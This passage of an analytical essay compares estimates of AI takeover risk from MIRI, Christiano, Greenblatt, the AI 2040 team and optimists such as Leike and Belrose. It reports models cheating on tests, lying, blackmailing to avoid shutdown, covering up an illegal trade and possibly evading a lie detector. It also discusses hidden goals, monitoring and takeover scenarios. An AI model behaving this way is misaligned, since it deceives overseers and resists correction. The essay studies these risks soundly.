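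Soares had criticized Carlsmith for multiplying too many steps, and he expected readers to accuse him of the reverse error, inflating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. He agrees that these conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is at least the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He doesn't think this chance is large, because during Covid the United States government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He says the only known variable that could overturn his whole argument is whether humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

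### The people MIRI blames

MIRI blames AI companies mainly for going ahead. It argues that racing to own superintelligence makes no sense because, like a suicide bomb, it would kill its builder along with everyone else. Many people in the industry reason differently. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) described the theory that one's own company will act more responsibly than any rival and so has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with some of Coxon's claims and wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could be lethal on an enormous scale. They would be knowing deployers in Carlsmith's model. Their reasoning is sound only if a careful company has much better odds of building it safely than a careless one, which MIRI denies.

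MIRI also blames the companies' culture. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence and admitted that its existing techniques wouldn't scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later amid resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had left it badly short of resources. In the supplement page *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the more cautious companies "still reckless". They accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them.

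Yudkowsky also faulted safety researchers, writing in 2022 that they mostly chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. MIRI likewise doubts that a well-funded crash program could recognize a solution that wouldn't kill everyone, because there are too few qualified judges and too many people with reasons to oversell their favorite idea. It calls this an organizational problem as well as a technical one. On this view, money and goodwill alone would leave the best-effort risk high.

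Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the supplement page that no team could build superintelligence safely with modern methods, and that even if it were remotely possible, the companies would almost certainly fumble it. Either cause would then be enough for disaster. The companies would still botch the job if researchers only partly fixed the methods, and even very careful companies would fail with the methods they have now. An estimate based on how much the risk would fall if only one cause were fixed would therefore attribute little of it to either. Only a decision not to build superintelligence deals with both causes at once.

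### From a pivotal act to a ban

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, and that if all the powerful actors refrained together, this would only delay the deadline unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. By 2024 MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication over alignment research, to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping isn't impossible and "might not even be all that hard".

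The *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. The United States and China would sign first. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs that use more than 10²² floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and ban those that use more than 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the proposed limit. Signatories would move any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities.

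The ceiling by itself wouldn't limit capabilities for long, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a run at the limit would match what a 10²⁵ run achieves today in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. As a last resort, it recognizes a right to attack facilities developing superintelligence, by cyber or military means.

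When people object that governments lack the will to act, MIRI replies that this is often true but can change suddenly, for instance after a frightening near miss. In autumn 2026, MIRI cited several rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, as signs that a global conversation had begun.

Under MIRI's assumptions, even a successful treaty would leave a lot of risk, because MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. If a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 45% chance of collapsing within 60 years. So the best-effort risk would depend mainly on how long governments can keep an agreement, and alignment researchers have no special knowledge of that.

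### The argument over the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew replies from people who worry about AI and people who don't. A Lawfare review concluded that the book's central thesis remained unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with premises it didn't fully explain.

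The blog post *Contra Collier on IABIED* takes up the last of Lawfare's questions and defends the claim that people get only one critical try. It argues that if a weaker system tries to take over the world and fails, people may learn something, but they still won't have worked with a system strong enough to succeed. A critic in the discussion replied that the central question was whether gradual progress gives people more than one try, and thought the post, like the book, assumed too much.

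Both sides could be right about different stretches of progress. If AI systems become good at hiding bad goals only shortly before they become able to take over, developers will already have seen most of the ways things go wrong, probably including some serious failures. If systems can hide their goals reliably much earlier, developers won't see the failures they most need to see, and methods that worked on systems that hid their goals badly will have to work on systems that hide them well. The size of the gap between the two abilities is an empirical question, and it could depend on how companies train their systems.

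Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are less sympathetic to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They aren't neutral, since they published the reply on the website of their company, Mechanize, and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They complain that the book offers almost no empirical evidence where it most needs some. Their charge of unfalsifiability has some merit. An aligned system and a patient deceiver would behave equally well before a takeover, so good behavior can't count for much against MIRI's theory.

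But parts of the theory can be tested. Yudkowsky suggested in 2022 that researchers could produce late-stage problems early, in weak systems. He thought this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on stronger systems. If fixes kept working from one generation of models to the next, his confidence would be harder to justify. Until somebody shows that, the lack of evidence is as good a reason to doubt a very low estimate as a 90% one.

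### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagreed that this stops them from learning much beforehand, since they can experiment on weaker systems, build small-scale versions of the failures they fear, and work on the theory. But he thought that nothing forces them to finish this work before they move on, and that they have no clear way to tell which small-scale failure resembles the real one. He concluded that having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a much smaller effect on the science. Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems can teach people a lot, but he treats the single try as the core of the technical problem and wrote that practically all of the real lethality comes from it.

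Christiano thought evolution was a weak analogy for training because nobody was steering it, and that animal breeding was a better one. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thought, people might plausibly have both traits at today's level of intelligence, though breeding might still fail at some level far beyond it. MIRI counters that training resembles evolution in the respect that matters, because it finds simple solutions that are just good enough and builds on them, so it tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal. The breeding analogy seems better for systems near human level, but it offers little insight into systems that understand the breeder's plans and want to change them.

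He also rejected the idea that a single system would suddenly invent world-beating technology. He expected that before any system could do that, weaker ones would already have transformed research, including alignment research, or caused a disaster in some more ordinary way. Yudkowsky answers that AI helpers would have the same problem as the systems they were supposed to check. He expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, even if their goals differ.

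Christiano and Soares were much closer on how the world would react. Christiano wrote that even if people agreed about the danger, there was a good chance they would respond in a completely unproductive way, and he called it wishful thinking to assume that humanity wouldn't let a catastrophe happen. So the gap between his 22% and Soares's 90% comes mostly from their different beliefs about how hard alignment is, and therefore how much a mediocre effort can achieve.

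By 2026 Christiano had moved closer to MIRI's view because he had become more pessimistic about the technical problem. He still disagrees with MIRI about how long the delay should last. He proposes halting improvements in training algorithms for months, while MIRI wants a worldwide ban that may have to outlast everyone now working on the problem.

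## Estimates that depend on how hard the world tries

MIRI's leaders think ordinary safety work hardly changes the odds of survival. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works mainly on preventing AI takeover, thinks the odds depend heavily on how much effort people make. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) distinguishes five levels of political will, meaning how much the people in charge are willing to spend, delay or give up to avoid losing control of AI.

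| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time it buys for safety work | What they do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and raise AI capabilities slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly |
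| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | Very little | Get what safety research they can from limited computing power, and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

A handoff is the point when people let AI systems do most of the work and make most near-term decisions. Greenblatt expects the handoff in Plan C to be fast and possibly makeshift.

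He puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Christiano's nearest equivalent to the 75% was about 50%, for systems that humans build. Moving from Plan D to Plan C would require the leaders of one company to change their minds. Moving from C to B would require action by the US government, and moving from B to A would also require action by its rivals.

### Checking the plans against an overall estimate

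In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Shlegeris a few months before the post, Greenblatt put the probability of a misaligned takeover at 35%, averaged over everything the world might do. He put the probability of any catastrophic outcome at 50%, which also includes authoritarian takeovers and other power grabs by people who would do very bad things with the world.

If his view didn't change between the podcast and the post, the 35% should equal the average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is:

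35% = Σ P(plan) × P(takeover given that plan)

The two ends of the scale and this total limit what the middle can look like. Plan A can't have much weight. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt calls a similar proposal from 2026 unlikely to happen, though worth pushing for. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 5% chance and Plan E a 10% chance. The other three plans must then have an average risk of

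(35% − 0.05 × 7% − 0.10 × 75%) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 32%

If Plan E has a 25% chance instead, the other three must average about 23%. Either way, the middle plans together cut the no-effort risk by more than half, and none of them requires a treaty with China.

This helps explain why he recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, and stresses the importance of company staff and leaders, even though Plan A is by far the safest. People inside a company can improve its Plan D, or push it toward Plan C, without waiting for governments to agree. With the illustrative 5% and 10%, moving 10 points of probability from the middle plans to Plan A would lower the total risk by about 2.5 points, as would lowering the average risk of the middle plans from 32% to 29%.

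### Why the best-effort figure is so low

Greenblatt, unlike Carlsmith and Christiano, estimates the risk at all three levels of effort: 75% with almost no effort, 35% with the effort he expects, and 7% with Plan A, the strongest response on his list. The effort he expects lowers the risk by 40 percentage points. If Plan A were certain, the risk would fall by another 28 points, four fifths of what remains.

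Plan A lowers the risk by giving researchers ten years to solve the technical problem, so the estimate doesn't blame most of the danger on people's choices alone, though it may appear to. If researchers learned nothing in that time, the world would face the same dangerous systems a decade later. The 28 points mostly come from futures in which alignment is too hard for a hurried effort but manageable for a patient one. An easier problem would have saved nearly all of these futures too, so they belong in the mixed category from the invented forecaster's example, which can't be assigned to either cause. The weak response accounts for 80% of Greenblatt's takeover risk if we improve only the response, and the difficulty of alignment accounts for nearly all of it if we only make alignment easier.

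Greenblatt has also guessed that takeover risk might fall from 50% to 5% if people did a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research very well and at the right time. This research would resemble today's and wouldn't depend on a deep theory of how minds work. The right time is when researchers have powerful but still limited AI systems that they can both study and use as assistants. The main goal would be to avoid systems that deliberately mislead their testers or do things that are obviously dangerous and unintended. He adds that some extra conceptual work would be necessary, that the size of the reduction is unclear, and that spending a billion dollars on the research now wouldn't simply work, because the results are hard to check.

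This is a tenfold reduction, and going from Plan E to Plan A gives about an elevenfold reduction. The baselines differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, it would be wrong to treat the delay and the research as separate safeguards and multiply their effects, since most of the delay's value comes from giving the research time.

A critic of the 50%-to-5% guess replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the techniques are likely to work or fail together. As a hypothetical example, ten independent techniques that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would together remove 89% of it. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 70% chance of being true, they can't remove more than 70% on average. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the 7%. To estimate a risk that low, Greenblatt has to be fairly confident that ten years of good work on alignment wouldn't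 fail.

The "four fifths" figure is also rough because the 7% describes futures in which Plan A happens, and those futures may be unusual. Governments that can keep a ten-year agreement are probably better than average at regulating, so some of the gap between 7% and 35% may come from their competence rather than from the plan. But governments may agree to such a plan only after frightening failures, which are more likely if alignment is hard. These effects push in opposite directions, and it's unclear which is larger.

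### AI 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project supplied the ideas for its alignment roadmap, so the scenario isn't independent of Greenblatt's work. The roadmap is written for a company in Plan C, which has much less time.

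The team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15% if the plan happens. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also says that loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues. According to Lawfare, he has changed his mind once about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

These figures give a second, rougher division. If the risk without a deal is 50%, the lowest figure that fits "more likely than not", then a 5% chance of a deal lowers the overall risk to about 48%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 43%. A certain deal would lower it to 15%, removing about two thirds of the risk. This calculation is too pessimistic in treating every world without the deal as a full-speed race, because the response would be different in some of them. It also treats "loss of control" and "total catastrophe" as the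 same event.

### How the extra years are supposed to help

The plan mainly aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen saying that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year. Under the deal, governments would forbid such runaway research and let progress continue at a more normal speed.

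Three other principles support this one. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centers, including their training methods, while customers' conversations stayed private. The deal would let several companies in several countries reach the frontier, so that no single project could use a large lead to take power. Computing power built during the deal would be easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. For example, the United States might put new data centers in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where the other country could disable them without starting a world war.

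Kokotajlo gives several reasons why alignment needs this much time. Because a system could hide its misalignment, developers can't just release it and fix whatever goes wrong. He also expects them to have to stop and repeat training runs, perhaps several times, on the way to superintelligence. Some safety methods may also make systems less efficient. For example, developers might want a system to keep reasoning in readable text even if a less readable design were ten times as efficient. Computing power that grows tenfold every year or two would soon make up for that loss, but without growth the choice would slow developers down tenfold.

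The alignment work has four stages. First, developers limit and monitor their AI systems so that even misaligned ones can't do much harm. Independently trained systems monitor one another, and teams of people try to break the defenses. Second, the developers use better data, redesigned training and tools for examining a model's internal workings to build systems that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to stay that way in every situation. Third, vast numbers of these systems do alignment research. Fourth, people use the results to build AI that they understand well or can even prove safe.

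Most of the hoped-for progress comes from the third stage. Kokotajlo thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly do in a few years what human researchers alone probably couldn't do in ten. The scenario includes a pause of about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up verification, and another in the 2030s, when AI reaches the limit of what people can control. The second can last indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

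### Failures that could happen even with the deal

Kokotajlo thinks the plan would most likely fail because a country's regulators approve a dangerous system that they wrongly think is safe. He worries about this most in the early years, before regulators have much practice. The next most likely failure is that the deal falls apart, perhaps because of something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan. The first failure involves both unsolved alignment and poor human judgment, and the second puts the world back into a race, so the 15% doesn't measure how often alignment turns out to be impossible.

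The team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of presidents, companies and AI systems. Most started a few months before AI research became automated and involved no deal. In a typical game, players trying to beat one another handed so much to the AI systems that misaligned systems could easily have taken over by the end. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, which was reckless deployment because they knew the alignment problem was unsolved.

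About ten games began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two games, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent, and they made little progress on alignment for several years. Then a new government lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

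These games can reveal ways a plan might fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are misaligned, so a game can't test how hard alignment is. The team that wrote the plan also ran the games. The games do suggest that the details of a slowdown matter, since a deal that adds years without producing research can leave the world about as unprepared as before.

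Some critics think the plan itself makes one of these failures worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapses and companies start racing again, the data centers built during the deal could make an intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been without a deal. Kokotajlo agrees that there might be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then, which is why the plan makes the new data centers easy to destroy.

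The researcher Tom Davidson would prefer to let software improve and restrict new computing power, because anyone who broke the deal would need a long time to build more data centers. Kokotajlo answers that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that he suspects new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of the current kind. But he calls Davidson's worries reasonable and says he would be very happy with a version of the plan that banned new data centers. The choice depends on whether governments would destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars when the time came, and Davidson's caution about that seems justified.

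### Soares on wrong answers

Soares called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is likely to be that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. He has some hope because the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to "Plan S", a complete shutdown, and he concludes that trying Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal".

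The AI Futures Project's replies to readers address part of this. One critic found it hard to believe that humans would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of human-level AI systems. The team replied that the scenario assumes controls work up to about the level of top human experts and that researchers then solve alignment within a couple of years. If alignment takes longer, the pause lasts longer. If controls fail before AI reaches that level, governments have to pause at a lower level, where controls still work.

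Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the assumption has failed. Soares worries that nobody will, because a wrong answer that looks right wouldn't lead anyone to extend the pause. Kokotajlo describes nearly the same event, regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, as the plan's most likely failure. He includes it in his 15%, while Soares thinks it will probably happen. Their disagreement therefore comes down to how well people could check alignment research done largely by AI systems that are smarter than they are in some respects and that nobody fully trusts yet. Transparency should help, because outside scientists could look for mistakes. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that total transparency and wide use would let academics, independent researchers and the public see evidence that would otherwise stay inside the companies. But many checkers can make the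 same mistake, especially if they use similar AI systems.

Kokotajlo objects to a full shutdown mainly because he thinks it wouldn't last. When it collapsed, AI development would resume at full speed, and people would have learned less during the pause. He also thinks a secret project is more dangerous when everyone else has stopped, and that people would lose the large benefits of AI that is still controllable. He says he might change his mind if he became convinced that governments could keep agreements stable for decades.

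One participant in the discussion proposed making a shutdown last longer by having governments destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Rebuilding all this would take 10–20 years, so there would be time to negotiate another agreement if the first one broke down. Chips are physical objects and easier to count than algorithms. The participant doubted that a small agency could police new algorithms, and imagined 200 overworked officials trying to decide whether an Indian company's slightly smarter model broke the rules while academics wrote to them about bias and environmental harm from data centers.

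The team replied that this might well be as good as Plan A or better. Its main reservation was that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if the world had destroyed its computing power, though it would gain little in a world with plenty of it. The participant answered that spies would probably find the project and that chips mostly wear out after about five years.

The best-effort figures, Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15%, are both for a slowdown that ends in superintelligence. If a long halt were stable, the strongest possible response might leave less risk than either figure. An unstable halt could be worse than Plan A, because the race would resume with the technical work undone.

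### Critics who think the problem is easier

Other critics doubt that alignment needs a special period of research. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety. He argues that there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash, and that engineers make flying safer by fixing small problems one at a time. In his view, alignment research is just part of making AI work better, and researchers won't find anything deep without contact with the systems. Maxwell Tabarrok made a related point in the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, asking what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, safe if AI had paused in 2023.

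Larsen told Tabarrok that the team wants developers to pause only after they build systems as capable as top human experts. Researchers would then have the systems they need to study, which answers the argument about contact. The aviation comparison has another weakness. Unlike an airplane with a cracked wing, a misaligned AI might behave better during inspections. If serious misalignment always caused small accidents early on, Decker would be right and the no-effort risk would be far below 75%. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo expect at least some of it to stay hidden.

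Some people reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence any time soon. Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong about the timing, but agrees that anyone who holds that view should oppose the plan, because it would have real costs and mostly illusory benefits. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence will come soon. He suggested that the two sides agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have already moved quickly past events they once called alarm bells.

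### Whether governments would agree

The most common objections are political, and the team has partly conceded them by giving the plan only a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo says a major deal with China, a large slowdown by the companies and total research transparency each seem unlikely, with the last probably the least likely. So a critic who says "this will never happen" is arguing that the plan's chance is lower, not disputing the 15%.

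The most specific objections concern China. Two commentators quoted by Mowshowitz argue that China would never accept a deal that kept it behind and that the United States would insist on staying ahead, as it does in the scenario, where it keeps its lead in computing power throughout. Another reader complained that the team had explained why the deal would be good for the average Chinese citizen, but not for Xi and his inner circle, who would lose power at home and abroad. Someone replied that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race, which could leave them with no power at all. That is a decent answer only if they believe they are losing and that losing would be so bad. The same person said that Chinese leaders currently see AI as merely an important economic and military technology.

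A reader of the team's announcement suggested that if an American government came to believe in superintelligence, it might take over the AI companies, which would be popular and wouldn't require an agreement with anyone. The reader doubted that a government could believe in the danger and still leave the technology in private hands. The team's plan depends on several competing companies, so nationalization might bring the delay without the protection against concentrated power.

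Mowshowitz's general reply is that policies that look politically impossible can happen quickly once the reasons are strong enough, as lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments did during Covid. Kokotajlo says the people his team consulted, including some in Washington, know what is feasible now but not what will be feasible in a few years. Both points are fair reasons to doubt confident pessimism, but they give less support to any particular probability. Crises also produce bad policy quickly. In the tabletop games, leaders often reversed course and cooperated on a shutdown after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data center, but it was usually too late by then.

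Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. China would be more likely to take the offer seriously after the United States had restricted itself, and some of the benefits would come even if the talks failed. Chinese progress also depends a lot on American progress, so slowing it would slow China too. Greenblatt also thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves, and that a badly executed deal could develop into a better one. If he is right, the risk falls gradually as the response improves, and how much of the deal happens matters more politically than whether all of it does.

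A stronger response could also increase other dangers. Ramez Naam, one of the critics Mowshowitz answers, called the proposals a well-intentioned recipe for authoritarianism because they would give governments extensive control over computing. Kokotajlo replies that each country would regulate its own companies, with no global authority, and that rapid intelligence explosions and secrecy would make an AI dictatorship easiest. He thinks people who worry only about dictatorship should still prefer Plan A to racing. His case is persuasive if governments keep the transparency and the competition between companies. If they keep only the controls, the plan could lower the 35 points Greenblatt gives to misaligned takeover and raise the 15 he gives to everything else.

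## Estimates that put most of the risk in misuse and racing

Greenblatt assigns 35 of his 50 percentage points of risk to takeover by misaligned AI. Some other writers expect alignment to go fairly well and think most of the danger comes from what people will do with AI systems that work as intended.

### A worked case

A blogger who reviewed MIRI's 2025 book and disagreed with its title puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer puts the chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at "maybe about 8%". If the two risks don't overlap, they total about 10.6%, and misalignment accounts for about a quarter of that.

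The 2.6% comes from five things that could save humanity. The reviewer judged each one assuming the others fail, much as Cappelen and colleagues do with their survival stories.

| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods turn out to be enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed where today's fail | 70% | 8.1% |
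| A frightening near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The multiplication is correct. The two steps about alignment methods cut the risk by a factor of 11, and the other three together cut it by a factor of 3.5. If neither alignment step could succeed, the estimate would be 29%. If each had a 30% chance of success and everything else stayed the same, it would be 14%.

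The reviewer trusts today's methods because developers deliberately train AI to behave well in many settings and can heavily punish harmful behavior, whereas evolution never tried to stop people from using birth control. Models so far seem friendly, and their written reasoning hasn't shown them planning a takeover, although they aren't yet good at hiding their plans. If today's methods fail, the reviewer hopes for lie detectors, staged opportunities to misbehave, and help from AI systems that are not yet dangerous. MIRI would reply that these measures could all fail on a system strong enough to take over, an objection that applies to both alignment steps.

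A reader similarly objected that mistakes in the five guesses are probably correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 75% chance of being easy, in which case today's methods and better ones each work 90% of the time, and a 25% chance of being hard, in which case each works 10% of the time. Today's methods then work 70% of the time overall, as the reviewer thinks. But if they fail, the problem is probably hard, so better methods work only 30% of the time, and the final risk is 6% instead of 2.6%. The reviewer did mean each figure to take the other failures into account. Still, it's odd to give better methods the same 70% after learning that the ordinary ones would have killed everyone.

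The 2.6% also depends on how people behave. Better methods only help if companies use them, and the near-miss step depends entirely on how the world reacts. The reviewer expects an AI disaster worse than Chernobyl before any system can take over, and thinks people would respond as they did to nuclear power. If a race cut the chance that better methods succeed from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%, takeover risk would rise to 9%. That is more than the reviewer gives to all the other ways of using AI to ruin the future. Racing would have caused the whole increase, but under the reviewer's scheme it would count as misalignment.

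The review doesn't derive the 8% step by step. It also doesn't say how much of it comes from war, terrorism or dictatorship, which is understandable in a review of a book about misalignment. As a result, nobody can check the 8%, which is the larger part of the total.

### Belrose and Pope's 1%

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, quoted and answered the essay that December in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

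Belrose and Pope argued that engineers can read and change every number inside an AI model, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts all of those numbers directly, so if part of a model were planning a murder, training would tend to turn that part into something that improved performance. Engineers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment exactly. Parents and teachers have much cruder tools, and most children still grow up reasonably decent.

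Byrnes thought much of this was plausible for systems trained like the chatbots of 2023. He expected the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and keep learning while in use, so it would change after any test. He also said he would be pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Somebody who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as intensely. Others may think it's wrong to make AI that has no aims of its own, or may simply want to see what happens. If such an AI were capable enough, it could escape human control even if everybody knew how to build an obedient one.

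Belrose replied that the 1% left out "misuse-flavored failure modes", so this part of the argument was out of scope. Belrose also thought that well-behaved AI systems would probably keep rogue ones in check, because decent people have more or less kept bad people under control for millennia. Someone cited the slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans as counterexamples. The 1% therefore applies mainly to a world where people want to control AI and use the available tools to do it. Byrnes was estimating something broader, which explains part of the gap between them.

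An estimate can depend a lot on how the risk is defined. Another optimist in the same discussion first put the risk below 5%, and a year later said it was more like 20%. They had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic about the technical problem. But they had mostly been thinking of extinction the first time, and the second figure included outcomes such as permanent totalitarianism.

Pope's position seems to have stayed much the same. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, an undated profile from Pope's time as a doctoral student there, he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He worries more about a few organizations controlling AI, about censorship, and about one group's values becoming permanent.

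### The optimists of 2025 and 2026

The optimists now have much more evidence than Belrose and Pope had. Jan Leike, who has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever. His essay, *Alignment is not solved*, describes a scare in early 2025, when some of the first models trained with far more reinforcement learning behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied.

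Later models did better in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another judges what the model does. By this measure, Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Anthropic also added some training material aimed at behavior like blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and that behavior fell to essentially zero in its tests.

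A model might do well on tests only because it recognizes them. Leike reported that Anthropic had found and removed a dataset that was making one model much more suspicious of being tested. The model then became both less suspicious and less misaligned, so he guessed that test recognition explains only a small part of the progress. That is decent evidence that simple fixes work on models whose outputs people can still read and understand, a situation Leike calls "easy mode". He says nobody has solved the problem of checking systems whose work people can't follow. He hopes to build AI researchers about as good as humans, make sure they are trustworthy, and let them solve it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, expresses the same two opinions, that most current models are pretty well aligned and that the hard part is still to come.

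In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak draws alignment improving as models become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. The graphs sketch his intuitions and contain no data. He thinks the best news is that models don't seem to scheme or collude much, so developers can use them to monitor one another. The worst news, in his view, is that society isn't ready and shows no sign of getting ready. One of his examples is a government with a data center full of tireless AI tax inspectors, who would do exactly what they were told and could make life impossible for anybody it disliked. Barak calls this unreadiness perhaps the best argument for a pause in AI development, but he rejects a pause because he doubts that it's feasible or that governments would use the time well.

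Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025, saying there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had explained why a month earlier in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though he said he wasn't fully convinced. In one test he cites, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade and covered it up after its managers hinted that they needed results. Clear instructions against or for such behavior moved the rate to nearly 0% or 100%, so he thinks the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. In another experiment, researchers built a lie detector from a model's internal activity and trained the model against it, which cut the rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Yudkowsky has objected that such training may partly teach a model to evade the detector, and the experiment can't rule that out for much more capable systems. The future dangers Garriga-Alonso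 lists include a permanent dictator, bioterrorism, and economic incentives that destroy everything of value.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most systematic list. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared in a data center. He lists five risks:

- The geniuses have hostile goals of their own.
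- They follow instructions, and terrorists use them for destruction.
- They follow instructions, and a dictator or a rogue company uses them to seize power.
- They are peaceful, but they wreck the economy.
- The world changes so fast that it becomes unstable.

He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". Models learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text, and he sees little sign that they pursue one narrow goal at any cost. He still considers misalignment a real risk because models behave strangely, sometimes in ways that could be destructive. For example, a model might decide that it's playing a video game and that the way to win is to kill everybody.

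Few of these people give numbers. Leike, Barak and Garriga-Alonso gave no probability in these essays. Amodei wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He hasn't divided that figure among his categories, and the two statements may assume different amounts of effort. The public mostly sees undivided figures like this one. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers debate odds of 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

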